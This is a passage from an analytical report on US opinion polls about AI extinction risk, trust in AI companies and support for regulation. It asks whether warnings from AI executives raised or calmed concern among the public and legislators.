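Concern was slightly lower in the second YouGov poll, almost six months after the risk statement, which suggests that the executives did not cause lasting alarm. Concern may have risen in June and then faded. The 2024 figure, reported by MarketingProfs, comes from a period when Altman and Amodei were talking more about AI's benefits. That fits the idea that their warnings had kept concern up, but people may simply have become used to chatbots. YouGov found that concern then rose between March and mid-2025.

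A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* objected that the survey question mixes up how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

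The later figures differ sharply by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same executives' warnings over those three years, so the warnings alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Conservatives may have followed a Republican administration that opposed restrictions, or liberals may have come to distrust an industry they associated with that administration.

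### Polls around the September 2026 warnings

Americans' views of AI already leaned negative before Amodei called for a slowdown. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five national surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views in each. Four of the five were complete by July. In the largest, which the Pew Research Center ran from 22 to 28 June with 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, when Pew asked a slightly different version of the question, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one.

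Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random and left out panels that anyone can join, which can give badly distorted results. YouGov's panel is open to anyone, so its trend over time is more trustworthy than its exact percentages.

Demand for regulation was also high before September. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported in May that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

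Several pollsters surveyed the public again after Amodei's essay and Coxon's resignation. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. From 24 to 28 September, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 points. About eight in ten also thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

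Some journalists credited the executives with raising public concern about AI. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, and linked the result to recent warnings from industry figures. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll to mean that most Americans believed what AI leaders had told them. But a poll taken after a warning can't show that the warning persuaded anyone without an earlier figure to compare it with.

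The available comparisons give mixed results. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. The Economist and YouGov polled Americans from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid increase in worry. Both findings could be right, since someone can become more afraid of a rogue AI without expecting a chatbot to make daily life worse. Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to company heads' warnings, because the public was also hearing about the hacking incidents and about Coxon.

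Public worry about AI does not necessarily put pressure on legislators. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked at least two other issues higher. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work in advocacy and communications, so they have a practical reason to learn which messages succeed, but also a stake in the kind of campaign they recommend.

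Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that by late September, 71% of respondents said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Saying this to a pollster doesn't commit anyone to act on it, and voters who mean it may still choose a candidate for other reasons.

### High concern and low trust

Most people don't trust AI companies to manage the danger, which suggests that the warnings haven't reassured the public. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 24% had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. In the same survey, 86% favoured making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down, and 9% were against it.

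Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June that asked more directly about motives. In the survey, 43% said the main purpose of the regulations AI companies had proposed for themselves was to benefit the companies, 9% said it was to protect the public, 15% said both motives counted equally, and the rest weren't sure. Yet 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. Amodei had proposed much the same thing that month. Many people evidently suspect the companies of writing rules for their own benefit but still want strict rules, so accusations of regulatory capture need not weaken public support for a law.

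Polls by advocacy groups had similar results, though these groups want regulation and chose the questions. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to an outright ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which had published the pause letter, found that technology companies ranked fourth among the bodies Americans thought should decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

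Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has both risen and fallen during the years of warnings. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to do so, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The question covers any business that uses AI, so it is only a rough guide to opinion of OpenAI or Anthropic. People who distrust the companies do not necessarily trust the government. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that majorities of every age group and education level had this doubt.

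High concern and low trust together are strong evidence that the executives did not calm the public. Support for outside rules might have been slightly higher if the companies had never talked about their safety work, but with 86% in favour of independent standards, it had little room to rise.

### What legislators think

The argument that the warnings were reassuring is mainly about lawmakers, who may hear them quite differently from their voters. A voter sees a clip of Altman on the news, while a senator may question him for two hours, meet his staff and receive private briefings, and could come away trusting him much more than the public does. Booker and Blumenthal both praised him in 2023, though neither took that as a reason to leave OpenAI alone.

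*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023. The officials were both optimistic and pessimistic about AI, and their approval varied widely depending on how it was used. But ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so a change between the two surveys could reflect its release as easily as its makers' warnings. Local officials also have little say over frontier models. Wei and colleagues' interviews were more relevant to Congress, but they covered how companies influence policy in general, not the effect of any particular warning.

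Congress is too small for the experiment that would settle how lawmakers respond to these warnings. Even if all 535 voting members took part and researchers compared just two versions of a warning, they could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. The country's roughly 7,400 state legislators would make a better sample. They have also passed the only binding American rules on frontier safety, so they have had to decide whether to act on such warnings.
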